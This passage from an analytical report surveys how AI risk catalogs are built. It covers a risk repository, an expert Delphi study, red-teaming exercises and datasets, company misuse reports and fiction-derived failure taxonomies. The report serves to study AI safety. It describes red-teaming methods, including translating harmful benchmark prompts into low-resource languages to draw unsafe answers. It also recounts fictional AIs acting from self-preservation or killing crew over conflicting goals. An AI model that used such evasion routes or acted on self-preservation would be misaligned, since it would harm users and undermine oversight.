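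Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy acts as a "lens". They tried to limit its influence by sorting entries according to their original wording, which helps people who read individual entries but does little for researchers who use only the category totals. Allaham and colleagues also sorted news coverage into the taxonomy's seven domains, and the MIT team used the same taxonomy to sort governance documents. If such studies agree on the main types of AI risk, that is partly because they started with the same categories.

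A harm can enter the repository only if it appears in a broad, English-language classification. The inclusion rules exclude commentaries, theses, and lists limited to one industry, place or type of risk. A paper only about AI welfare wouldn't qualify, so the figure of 3% understates how much experts have written on the subject. A taxonomy of errors in medical diagnosis wouldn't qualify either, even if it described harms that no general framework mentions.

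Pooling partial lists covers more risks than any one list does. The average framework covers 8 subdomains and the most complete covers 20, while the pool covers 24. Suppose each framework independently has a 7% chance of mentioning a given risk. Ten frameworks would have a 48% chance of missing it (0.93¹⁰), but 74 frameworks would have only a 0.5% chance (0.93⁷⁴). If the chance of a mention were 3%, 74 frameworks would still miss the risk about 10% of the time.

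The taxonomy can also grow. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) counted 23 subdomains in December 2024, and by the following spring the taxonomy had a 24th, for risks from interacting AI systems. The frameworks added in December 2025 included Li and colleagues' analysis of 499 real incidents and a MITRE report based on 135 real incidents involving chatbots, so the pool isn't limited to risks that experts have imagined.

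Pooling works best when frameworks miss different things. The calculation above assumes that the frameworks are independent, but those whose writers review one another's work aren't. If every writer overlooks a harm for the same reason, perhaps because it mostly affects people who don't publish in English, it will be missing from all 74 frameworks, and adding many more by writers who overlook it too wouldn't help.

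### Asking 272 experts

The repository's entries don't include likelihood or severity, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge both in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the highest-status member, and the repetition lets them correct misunderstandings.

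An expert needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance to qualify. The team sent invitations, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people put themselves forward. Of the 826 people it invited through channels it could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the final 272 participants included risk managers at large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe.

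The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one general question about their top concerns. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each of the 24 subdomains, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the five years to late 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. A **catastrophe** meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

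| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

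The order of these five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic protections, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

The 18 figures can't be combined into an overall chance of at least one catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about it and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. With exactly a 10% chance for each risk, the overall chance would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if the same few events would cause all 18.

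They also give several reasons why the individual figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than other experts, and the participants rated their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest. In long-range forecasting tournaments, specialists have often given much higher chances of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The percentages are best treated as a measure of how worried informed people are.

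"Catastrophe" is also a more mundane word in this study than it sounds. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the total would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceeded $20 billion a year, which over five years comes to the same $100 billion. Whether or not that estimate is right, an expert who reasons this way can give fraud a high chance of catastrophe without picturing a single terrible event. (The team had originally set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than that every year.)

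### Rating a fixed list

Saeri and colleagues chose the MIT taxonomy partly because they wanted clearly distinct categories that together covered every risk. The taxonomy doesn't fully meet either criterion. Slattery and colleagues say that their domains overlap, and the taxonomy could at most cover every risk in the literature they reviewed.

The overlap affects the ranking. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons", as Saeri and colleagues note, so two of the top five risks may partly be the same disaster. Competition between developers mostly does damage by making other risks worse, and an expert who rates it highly may be thinking of the accidents and weapons that already appear elsewhere on the list.

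Broad categories also hide differences. "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf model. A government can't tell from the category's single figure of 21% which of these to prepare for.

A fixed list also prevents experts from rating a 25th risk. They could describe one in their comments, but it wouldn't appear in the rankings. Experiments with incomplete lists also suggest that people often fail to notice what is missing. The experts weren't entirely independent of the list. Many of the study's co-authors served on the panel, and the co-authors include Scott McLean and Rokas Gipiškis, whose frameworks are among the repository's sources.

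A listed risk can still be impossible to rate properly. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not harm to AI systems. Experts rating AI welfare therefore had to adapt the scale for human rights, and their comments showed they found this difficult. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

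Saeri and colleagues suspect that the scale may also favour some threats over others, because it is easier to imagine a security disaster causing a million deaths than a gradual social change causing equivalent harm. Consistent with this, over-reliance on AI came eighth when all the experts could pick their three greatest concerns from the 24, but twentieth on the severity scale. The gap could mean that the scale misses something important about over-reliance. It could also mean that people outside the speciality overestimate it, since only those who claimed relevant knowledge gave severity ratings.

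The panel did give weight to several diffuse threats, though. Concentration of power, competition and false information all made the top five, and environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10% with protections in place. The contrast with the repository is especially clear for competition, which made up 1% of entries there in 2025, so a catalog-maker who set priorities by counting entries would have put it near the bottom.

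### What experts can see that incident records can't

Experts can judge a harm by its mechanism before any cases occur. No incident database contains an AI-enabled pandemic, but a biologist can say which steps of making a pathogen are difficult and whether a model helps with them. Experts can also judge when action would be useful, which a record of past harms doesn't show. One panellist chose loss of human control over decisions as a top concern because the worst outcomes might come later, while the best opportunities to prevent them might fall within the next five years.

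Experts can also recognise harms that show up only in statistics. One expert described the formulas that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then become less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert suggested that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. A researcher can find the pattern by comparing thousands of patients, but neither the patient nor the doctor can see the error in a single case, and reporters are unlikely to hear of it. These deaths would therefore not pass the detection and attribution filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

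The same expert then asked what the formula should be compared with. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, abandoning the formula might not save them. Incident records describe what happened after someone used a system, but seldom what would have happened without it.

Expert judgement isn't fully independent of news coverage, since experts read the news too. One panellist cited a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots to support a rating for toxic content. When a panel and an incident database identify the same threat, they may be relying on the same few articles. But some experts know about failures that no newspaper has covered. One panellist, describing red-team tests of AI projects, reported a strong trend towards tools that make cybercrime and fraud easier for beginners.

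## How red-teaming and misuse reports by companies define threats

Red-teaming means deliberately provoking harmful behaviour in an AI system. Its main advantage as a source is that testers can find a failure before it hurts anyone. Companies' misuse reports describe real attempts to do harm. In both cases, whoever looks for threats also decides what counts as one, and that is often the company that built the system.

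### How an exercise produces categories

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an unusually full record of these decisions for an early exercise. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe asking 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers produced 38,961 attacks. They saw a short list of example topics but could choose their own. After each message they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the workers decided what it meant as they went.

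The team categorized the attacks afterwards, using a language model to place similar conversations close together on a map and then labelling the clusters by hand. Besides the expected clusters of hate speech and violence, they found a small one about animal abuse and another of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. Separately, reviewers gave each of 1,000 sampled attacks up to two of 20 topic tags. The team based these tags partly on earlier lists, namely existing taxonomies and industry moderation guidelines, and partly on the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers still used the tag "Other" often, which suggests that 20 tags weren't enough.

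Collecting attacks first and sorting them later lets in unexpected harms, but each category's share then depends heavily on who took part. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers were paid per set of conversations, and some submitted near-identical requests for insults, which will have inflated the share of offensive language. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, none gave an age under 25 and only two were 65 or over.

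Red-team workers disagreed about what they had found. When three reviewers re-rated a sample, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49.

Fixing the categories first creates counterparts to most of these problems. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed one practitioner who had set 22 categories before testing and another who had sorted real users' conversations into six types of risk afterwards. Fixed categories make it easy to check that testers have tried everything on the list, but harms outside it may go unnoticed. Categories made afterwards can include unexpected harms, but someone still has to decide which conversations belong together. Ganguli and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches,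 and their "Other" tag is a good reason to do so.

### Test sets pass on their definitions

A successful attack can become a permanent test. Researchers collect the prompts that produced harmful answers and publish them as a dataset, and other teams run those prompts on new models. Anthropic's collection is one of four major red-teaming datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare.

Of the 22 practitioners interviewed, ten had reused existing datasets and twelve had made their own. Those who reused a dataset usually took its definition of harm along with its prompts. Some had few alternatives when they started. Others wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier papers, which is good scientific practice but also gives researchers a reason to keep using an old dataset after its gaps have become obvious.

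Practitioners changed what their datasets included. One removed 100 copyright prompts whose labels seemed wrong, and another chose mostly requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. A third built a dataset about social stigmas and kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Each choice is defensible, but someone who later downloads the data may not know how the listed harms were chosen.

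One interviewee considered a test set representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy of language-model risks. That taxonomy appears to be the DeepMind one that the MIT team built its repository from, so the test set and the repository probably aren't independent.

All 22 interviewees had a computer science background, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so their habits may differ from those of company teams. But the published literature shows much the same pattern of reuse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 53 reused an existing taxonomy, 19 used none and only four proposed one. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

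The definition of a threat is often implicit in the software that grades a model's answers. Wan and colleagues gave eight automated evaluators the same 520 answers from one model. The evaluators counted between 1.9% and 7.7% of them as successful attacks, while a human annotator counted 5.0%. The evaluator with the highest figure has no category for misinformation. Across two models, it missed 35 answers that the annotator had marked as harmful, 23 of which were responses to requests for misinformation. It offset these misses largely by flagging refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons.

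A test can report a lot of harm and still miss an entire type. The human labels offer only a point of comparison, because they came from one person. Anyone who turns test results into a catalog needs to know what the evaluator could recognise, because a score of zero for misinformation may only mean that the evaluator wasn't checking for it.

### Microsoft's distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking

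Running a fixed set of prompts on a new model is closer to benchmarking than to exploration. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft, stresses that benchmarks "measure preexisting notions of harm". They are good for comparing models. Red-teaming takes far more human effort but can find new kinds of harm, which benchmarks may later measure.

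The Microsoft team starts from what a product can do and where people will use it. It then asks what damage could follow and works backwards to the failures that might cause it. A language model used as a creative writing assistant needs different tests from the same model used to summarise patients' records. A small model with little knowledge of chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons.

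This approach produces some tests of ordinary use, with no attacker involved. In one, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, made 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the genders by hand. In another, testers played users who had lost someone close or were thinking of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a system produces it for an innocent user than when it produces the same content for an attacker, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

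Their paper offers lessons and five case studies but no count of new harms, so it is better evidence that red-teaming can extend a catalog than of how often it does. Microsoft also controls the list, since its red team and its Office of Responsible AI define categories of harmful content together, following the company's own standard.

### The threat-model coverage gap

A benchmark's **threat model** is the set of harms, attacks and settings that its makers chose to include. Automated attackers now find more vulnerabilities than human testers on several standard benchmarks, and at lower cost, so some researchers have concluded that human testers are becoming dispensable. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects that searching a threat model is a different task from noticing what is missing from it, and that a program can do the first very thoroughly without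 doing the second. Gaikwad calls the difference between the population a threat model covers and the population that uses the system the **threat-model coverage gap**.

Gaikwad's first parallel comes from cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by the strength of their mathematics. Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost none of it came from breaking the mathematics. Criminals had exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and careless human procedures, which the proofs, though sound, did not cover.

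Medicine is the other parallel. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early-stage drug trials, so doctors had data on doses and side effects mainly from men. Manufacturers likewise calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had documented the effect by 2005, so finding a gap in the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

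These histories show that a careful test can miss a whole population, though Gaikwad chose cases where it did. To look for the same problem in AI, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1, an open model from 2024, 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe (9.3%), with at least five in each language.

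The test was small, and its 375 prompts were 75 requests in five translations, which is weaker evidence than 375 independent prompts would be. Software translated the prompts and judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. Microsoft's team tested a different model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well, though those languages have far more training text than Yoruba.

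Gaikwad's requests all came from an existing benchmark, so the experiment found known harms in untested languages but no missing category. It supports the idea that tests cover too few populations, but gives little evidence about whether automated testers could notice a harm that nobody had listed. Gaikwad says it would count against that part of the argument if an automated attacker, restricted to an English-centred taxonomy, found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local evaluators do. That is a fair test, and the claim remains unproven until someone runs it.

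Gaikwad accepts that it helps when companies fix omissions after release, as reports of real harm arrive, but points out that these reports depend on who can complain, in which language and to whom. A company that responds faster to the complaints it receives may still receive none from people it has overlooked.

### What short sessions miss

Most red-teaming is brief. Conversations in Anthropic's exercise usually lasted one to four turns, and 19 of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked on single-turn tests. Longer conversations reveal more vulnerabilities. The same researchers cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. But five turns may take a few minutes, while dependence on a companion chatbot can take months to develop. A tester can check whether the chatbot flatters a lonely user, but not whether that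 user will have stopped seeing friends months later. Users' own accounts are a better source for these long-term effects.

Adversarial testers also poorly represent people who trust the system, such as someone who asks a sensible medical question and follows a confident but wrong answer. Practitioners in the interview study rarely asked who was at risk, and generally tested for an unspecified average user rather than a specific group such as teenagers or older adults.

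Other harms arise only when an institution uses a model. A tester can show that a model ranks one invented job applicant below another, but the damage depends on how many employers use the model, whether anyone checks its rankings and whether applicants can appeal. Chat sessions also leave out officials' decisions, such as those that led to the Dutch benefits scandal. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a chatbot and not the recommendation systems or classifiers that also use language models.

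The victim of misuse may never have used the system, as when a student's classmates use an image generator to make a fake nude image of her. Red-teamers can find that the system will produce such an image, and many would record that as a serious failure, but they can't observe how far the image spreads or what her school does about it.

Even for deliberate misuse, a red-teaming session can end too soon to show how serious a threat is. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that red-teamers stop once harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could use it. They propose measuring "uplift", a person's performance on a task with AI divided by their performance without it. In an invented example, people complete two of ten steps with a search engine and six when they also have an AI model, so the uplift is 3. If they complete five steps without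 the model and six with it, the uplift is only 1.2, although a red-teamer might have recorded the same alarming answer in both cases.

### What they find before there is a victim

Testers have an advantage over journalists and incident databases when a harm can show up in a session. They see the failure happen, know an AI system caused it, and can save the conversation. A red-team finding has therefore already passed the detection, attribution and recording filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe. Microsoft's team, for example, built a prototype to see whether a language model could run a spoken scam. The team showed that the scam was technically feasible without waiting for someone to lose money, but couldn't show how many people would fall for it.

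Limited disclosure is the bigger obstacle for people compiling threat catalogs. Ganguli and colleagues say that most organisations have strong incentives not to share their findings, because the findings contain offensive material and may embarrass them. Vaccaro and colleagues add that companies often test in private and publish only short summaries. Someone compiling a catalog outside the company may therefore learn that testers examined a category but not what they found.

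### Inviting the public to test

Public red-teaming is an attempt to widen the group that does the probing. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, give two reasons for it. Company teams may be too uniform and may prefer the company's own classification of harms to the one users would give, and general taxonomies often don't fit the place where people will use a system. They describe three exercises from late 2024:

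- **A national pilot in the United States.** Any adult resident could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the three scenarios.
- **A conference exercise.** The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot and had them attack office software. The testers worked with six risk categories from an established typology, and also judged how useful the typology was.
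- **A challenge led by Singapore's government.** Testers looked for cultural and linguistic bias in nine countries and nine languages. The results are helping the government to develop new tests.

The Singapore exercise addresses Gaikwad's criticism most directly, because it changed the testers' languages and surroundings as well as their number. The American pilot let hundreds of people take part, but the organisers had already chosen their three tasks. Choosing the highest scorers for the next round also favoured people who were good at breaking systems, who may not be the most likely to notice a neglected harm. All three exercises were still organised events rather than months of daily use, and the American pilot excluded children.

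Kennedy and colleagues argue that the model is effective and that other countries can adopt it. They don't report how many harms the public found that company testers had missed, the figure a catalog-maker would most want. Asking testers to criticise the typology may be the most useful idea in the three exercises, because it lets them report missing categories.

### What companies report about misuse

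A developer sees some misuse that nobody else can because it can examine what customers ask its models to do, often before the intended victims know about it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They then work out what the customer was doing, identify the people responsible where they can, and close the accounts.

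Company reports still give only a partial view of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who misuse its models usually combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other companies' models, so each developer may see only one stage of an operation. A developer may also know more about what attackers tried to do than about what they achieved. When Anthropic investigated an extortion group that had broken into an energy company, it could report that the group *claimed* to control electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

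Developers then choose what to publish. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers romance scams and other fraud, a case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Its cases include espionage that Anthropic links to Russia, a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents.

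Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it usually does the most direct harm to the company whose model was copied. It may have wider consequences, but its inclusion in a list with biological misuse shows that a company's idea of a threat includes threats to the company. The list otherwise covers what customers do to others, so none of the seven areas would include a user who slowly becomes dependent on the chatbot.

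Anthropic says the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Selecting cases this way is sensible for warning other defenders, and it makes the report a good source of threats to include in a catalog. But a catalog-maker would learn almost nothing about how much weight to give each threat by counting the cases. The selection can also affect incident databases, because they include articles that journalists write about these reports.

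Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. This collection is less selective than a handful of case studies and should be a better guide to ordinary cyber misuse, although it includes only the accounts that Anthropic caught, and one person can hold several.

### How much skill misuse takes

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected 191 cases that news outlets, blogs and social media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used ordinary capabilities of generative AI, such as imitating a voice or producing text in bulk, rather than attacking the AI system itself. Most cases took very little technical skill. The most common aims were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%).

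Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world attacks on AI systems themselves. Nearly all the other attacks of this kind were demonstrations by researchers. Red-teamers may still have good reason to spend much of their time on such attacks, because news reports can miss them. If a fraudster gets round a model's safeguards to write a convincing message, a newspaper may report only the fraud. The researchers acknowledge that many such attacks may happen without publicity.

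The researchers also found uses that worried them but broke no company rule, such as flattering images of political candidates that weren't disclosed as AI-generated. A catalog built from banned accounts would miss these uses. Simple methods could also cause large losses. One company lost $25 million after fraudsters impersonated an employee's colleagues on a video call.

In 2023, "little skill" mostly described people doing simple things with AI. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that individuals were running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Marchal and colleagues' figures are therefore good evidence about early misuse, but not about how much damage unskilled people can do now.

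### Whose attackers get a report

Cybersecurity firms have published threat reports for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have studied what those reports leave out. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examines 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to activists, journalists, charities or other parts of civil society, and only 22 (4%) made those threats their main subject.

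They attribute this to commercial incentives. A public report advertises the firm's services, and it does so better when it features an unusual technique, a famous attacker and a victim who resembles a wealthy customer. An attack that used a simple trick on a charity has none of these. The explanation also fits the geography of the reports, since the commercial ones barely mentioned attacks on civil society in Africa and South America, while independent researchers and a helpline for activists recorded many.

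The 13% figure alone doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The independent reports can't establish that share either, because they have their own bias towards civil society, as the researchers acknowledge, and many come from Citizen Lab, which Deibert founded. A case study of one Russian hacking group provides a better test. Civil society made up 21% of the group's targets in one investigation and 36% in another, but was the main subject of only two of the 57 commercial reports about the group. Fifteen of the 57 (26%) at least mentioned it, so firms seem to have known about these victims and treated them as a side issue.

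AI developers have somewhat different incentives because they are describing abuse of their own products. They want to look vigilant without making those products look dangerous. Their reports also include threats to civil society, as in Anthropic's cases of surveillance against dissidents. But Anthropic chooses cases for novelty, much as the cybersecurity firms did, so its reports can give less coverage to frauds as they become common, as the news does with familiar harms.

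## How fiction and invented scenarios supply threats

Red-teamers and misuse investigators start from something an AI system did. Novelists, film-makers and scenario writers don't have to, so they can describe harms decades before any machine can cause them, as well as harms no machine will ever cause. Invented events reach threat catalogs in three ways. Researchers take failures from existing stories, familiar stories affect which threats people can imagine, and some researchers write new stories to find harms.

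### Failures taken from films and novels

A few researchers have classified fictional failures alongside real ones. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) describe dozens of failures and code most of them by who suffers and how, how far people intended the failure, how hard it was to prevent, and when in the product's life it arose. They list film plots separately, under "hypothetical failures", but code them the same way as real events.

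| Failure | Source | Human intention | Preventable | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks software gives workers erratic shifts | Reported | Negligent | Trivially | Design |
| Traffic cameras fine parked cars for speeding | Reported | Negligent | With some difficulty | Design, operation |
| Self-driving Uber kills a pedestrian | Reported | Negligent | With some difficulty | Testing |
| A military AI tries to destroy humanity (*Terminator*) | Film | Negligent, intentional | With great difficulty | Concept, operation |
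| An AI imprisons humanity to end conflict (*Colossus*) | Film | Negligent, intentional | With great difficulty | Concept, operation |
| Virtual assistants form intimate relationships with their users (*Her*) | Film | Accidental | With great difficulty | Design |

When Scott and Yampolskiy code films, they record only human intentions, so they have no code for the machine's malice in *Terminator*. Their codes instead describe people who deliberately built something dangerous, took too little care and couldn't stop it. That is a more useful catalog entry than "killer robots" because it identifies decisions that people could make differently.

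The preventability codes are less convincing. Scott and Yampolskiy coded every hypothetical failure as preventable only "with great difficulty", including the fairly gentle one in *Her*, but coded many of the reported failures as easier to prevent. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The pattern may also partly reflect storytelling, since films usually need problems that the characters can't quickly fix.

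Scott and Yampolskiy name five broad future scenarios: autonomous weapons, job losses, control failures, conscious AIs and self-replicating machines. Only job losses would count as mundane. None of the five is about bias, privacy or surveillance, which take up much of their list of reported failures.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, mined fiction on a much larger scale. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model then listed the decisions in each work, described the situations and suggested what else the machine could have done. The full list has 824 titles, 95 of which are science books rather than fiction. The researchers also had a model tag the reasons for bad decisions across 13,058 moments in 783 works. These were the ten most common:

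| Reason for the bad decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreting instructions | 14.8% |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% |
| Questionable assessment of risk | 11.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% |
| Lack of common sense | 3.7% |
| Lack of empathy | 0.5% |
| Emergent behaviour | 0.4% |
| Strategic advantage | 0.3% |

An engineer would recognise most of the threats in stories about AI. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has conflicting goals. It has to keep the crew safe but also hide the purpose of the mission from them, and it kills an astronaut when the crew become suspicious. Someone compiling a threat catalog could take the entry "instructions that conflict in a situation nobody planned for" from that story without believing that any computer will behave like HAL.

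The percentages need more caution than the categories. The model worked entirely from memory of each work, and that memory was sometimes wrong. In *The Terminator*, the defence system Skynet launches a nuclear strike because it sees humans as a threat to itself. In the model's version, Skynet reasoned that the strike would protect the planet. This mistake turns self-preservation into a utilitarian calculation. If such mistakes were common, the table would make fictional machines look less selfish than they are, but one known error isn't enough to tell. The percentages also count moments rather than works, with an average of about 17 moments per work, so a long television series could easily influence them more than a short story.

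### What a plot needs

Sermanet and colleagues admit that writers have to produce something "people are willing to pay for", and that this may steer attention away from the mundane problems real robots could face. Their results give some idea of how strong this commercial pressure is. Three people judged possible answers to 51 dilemmas from six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and *WALL-E*. Where all three agreed, the fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. Random answers would have matched about 52% of the time.

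Real machines seldom do that much worse than chance, because nearly all their decisions are routine. A novelist leaves out the thousand days on which the ship's computer adjusts the air supply correctly. (Six works, several of them famous for machines that go wrong, are also hardly a fair sample of science fiction.)

Fiction about AI usually needs a character who makes a choice with visible consequences. The benchmark has the same requirement, because the model searched for moments when a robot or AI made a decision. Many real failures, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, have no such moment. Nor does a hiring model that slightly disfavours one group. A novelist could write about either case, but the main character would probably be a rejected applicant or a stubborn official, and the software might hardly appear.

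Sermanet and colleagues go further and argue that the most common plot device, a powerful machine that misunderstands its instructions, doesn't match modern AI. In their test, a 2024 language model agreed with human judges 79.4% of the time, and up to 95.8% when given written rules. But the model was judging possible actions described in text. This is decent evidence that it could recognise what people wanted, and much weaker evidence about what it would do when pursuing its own goal or working under pressure. The stories were also familiar to the model. The result doesn't justify removing misunderstood instructions from a threat catalog.

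### Stories and what people find thinkable

Most people met intelligent machines in stories long before they used one. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then no longer need one another. They also hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

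Only the last of these fears requires a hostile machine. Obsolescence and alienation are close to what catalogs call job loss and emotional dependence, and both can develop gradually. So stories have let people imagine at least some mundane threats, although Cave and Dihal's four pairs don't show how much attention each fear receives. Cave and Dihal argue that such stories can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when they have little to do with the technology.

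In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) complains that film plots about villainous machines have taken over public discussion of the "singularity", the point at which intelligence far beyond today's human level would transform history. Eden explains that researchers who take the idea seriously mostly worry about indifference, where a machine harms people while pursuing some other goal, without hating anyone. Critics often attack the plot of *Terminator* instead of this concern, and some have attributed that plot to researchers who had explicitly rejected it.

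A vivid story can therefore make people take a threat less seriously. Someone who associates loss of control with a film about murderous robots may dismiss the whole subject as fantasy, including versions that require no malice. Eden draws this conclusion from years of organising conferences and editing essays on the subject, and doesn't measure how often it happens. Eden also says some science fiction has improved our understanding of AI, and describes the machines in *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler and more rational than those in *Terminator*.

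In the SciFi-Benchmark tags, fictional machines seem to cause harm through bad reasoning far more often than through spite, even if the model mislabelled some motives. The top four reasons account for 52.6% of the total, while self-preservation and strategic advantage, the two that sound most like a villain's, together account for 5.4%. This counts against the complaint that fictional machines are simply malicious. A stronger criticism is that they reason, reach a conclusion and act on it much as a person would. A reader who expects AI failures to look like that may not recognise a scoring formula as a threat.

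Stories can also distract people from a failure that has already happened. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a smiling robot on the International Space Station that stopped obeying the astronauts. Its resemblance to the fictional computer HAL made the event more famous, but they complain that the irresistible parallels obscured the real risk of a computer failing in a critical environment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to using stories as even a starting point for discussion. In the essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that nobody needs to believe a film for it to do damage. Once someone asks whether AI will turn out like *The Matrix*, the conversation is about that possibility and its variations, although a screenwriter picked it from an enormous number of others for reasons that had nothing to do with its likelihood.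 A story also commits to one detailed course of events, whereas a forecaster has to spread probability over many. (Psychologists have tested separately how vividness and added detail affect people's judgements of likelihood.)

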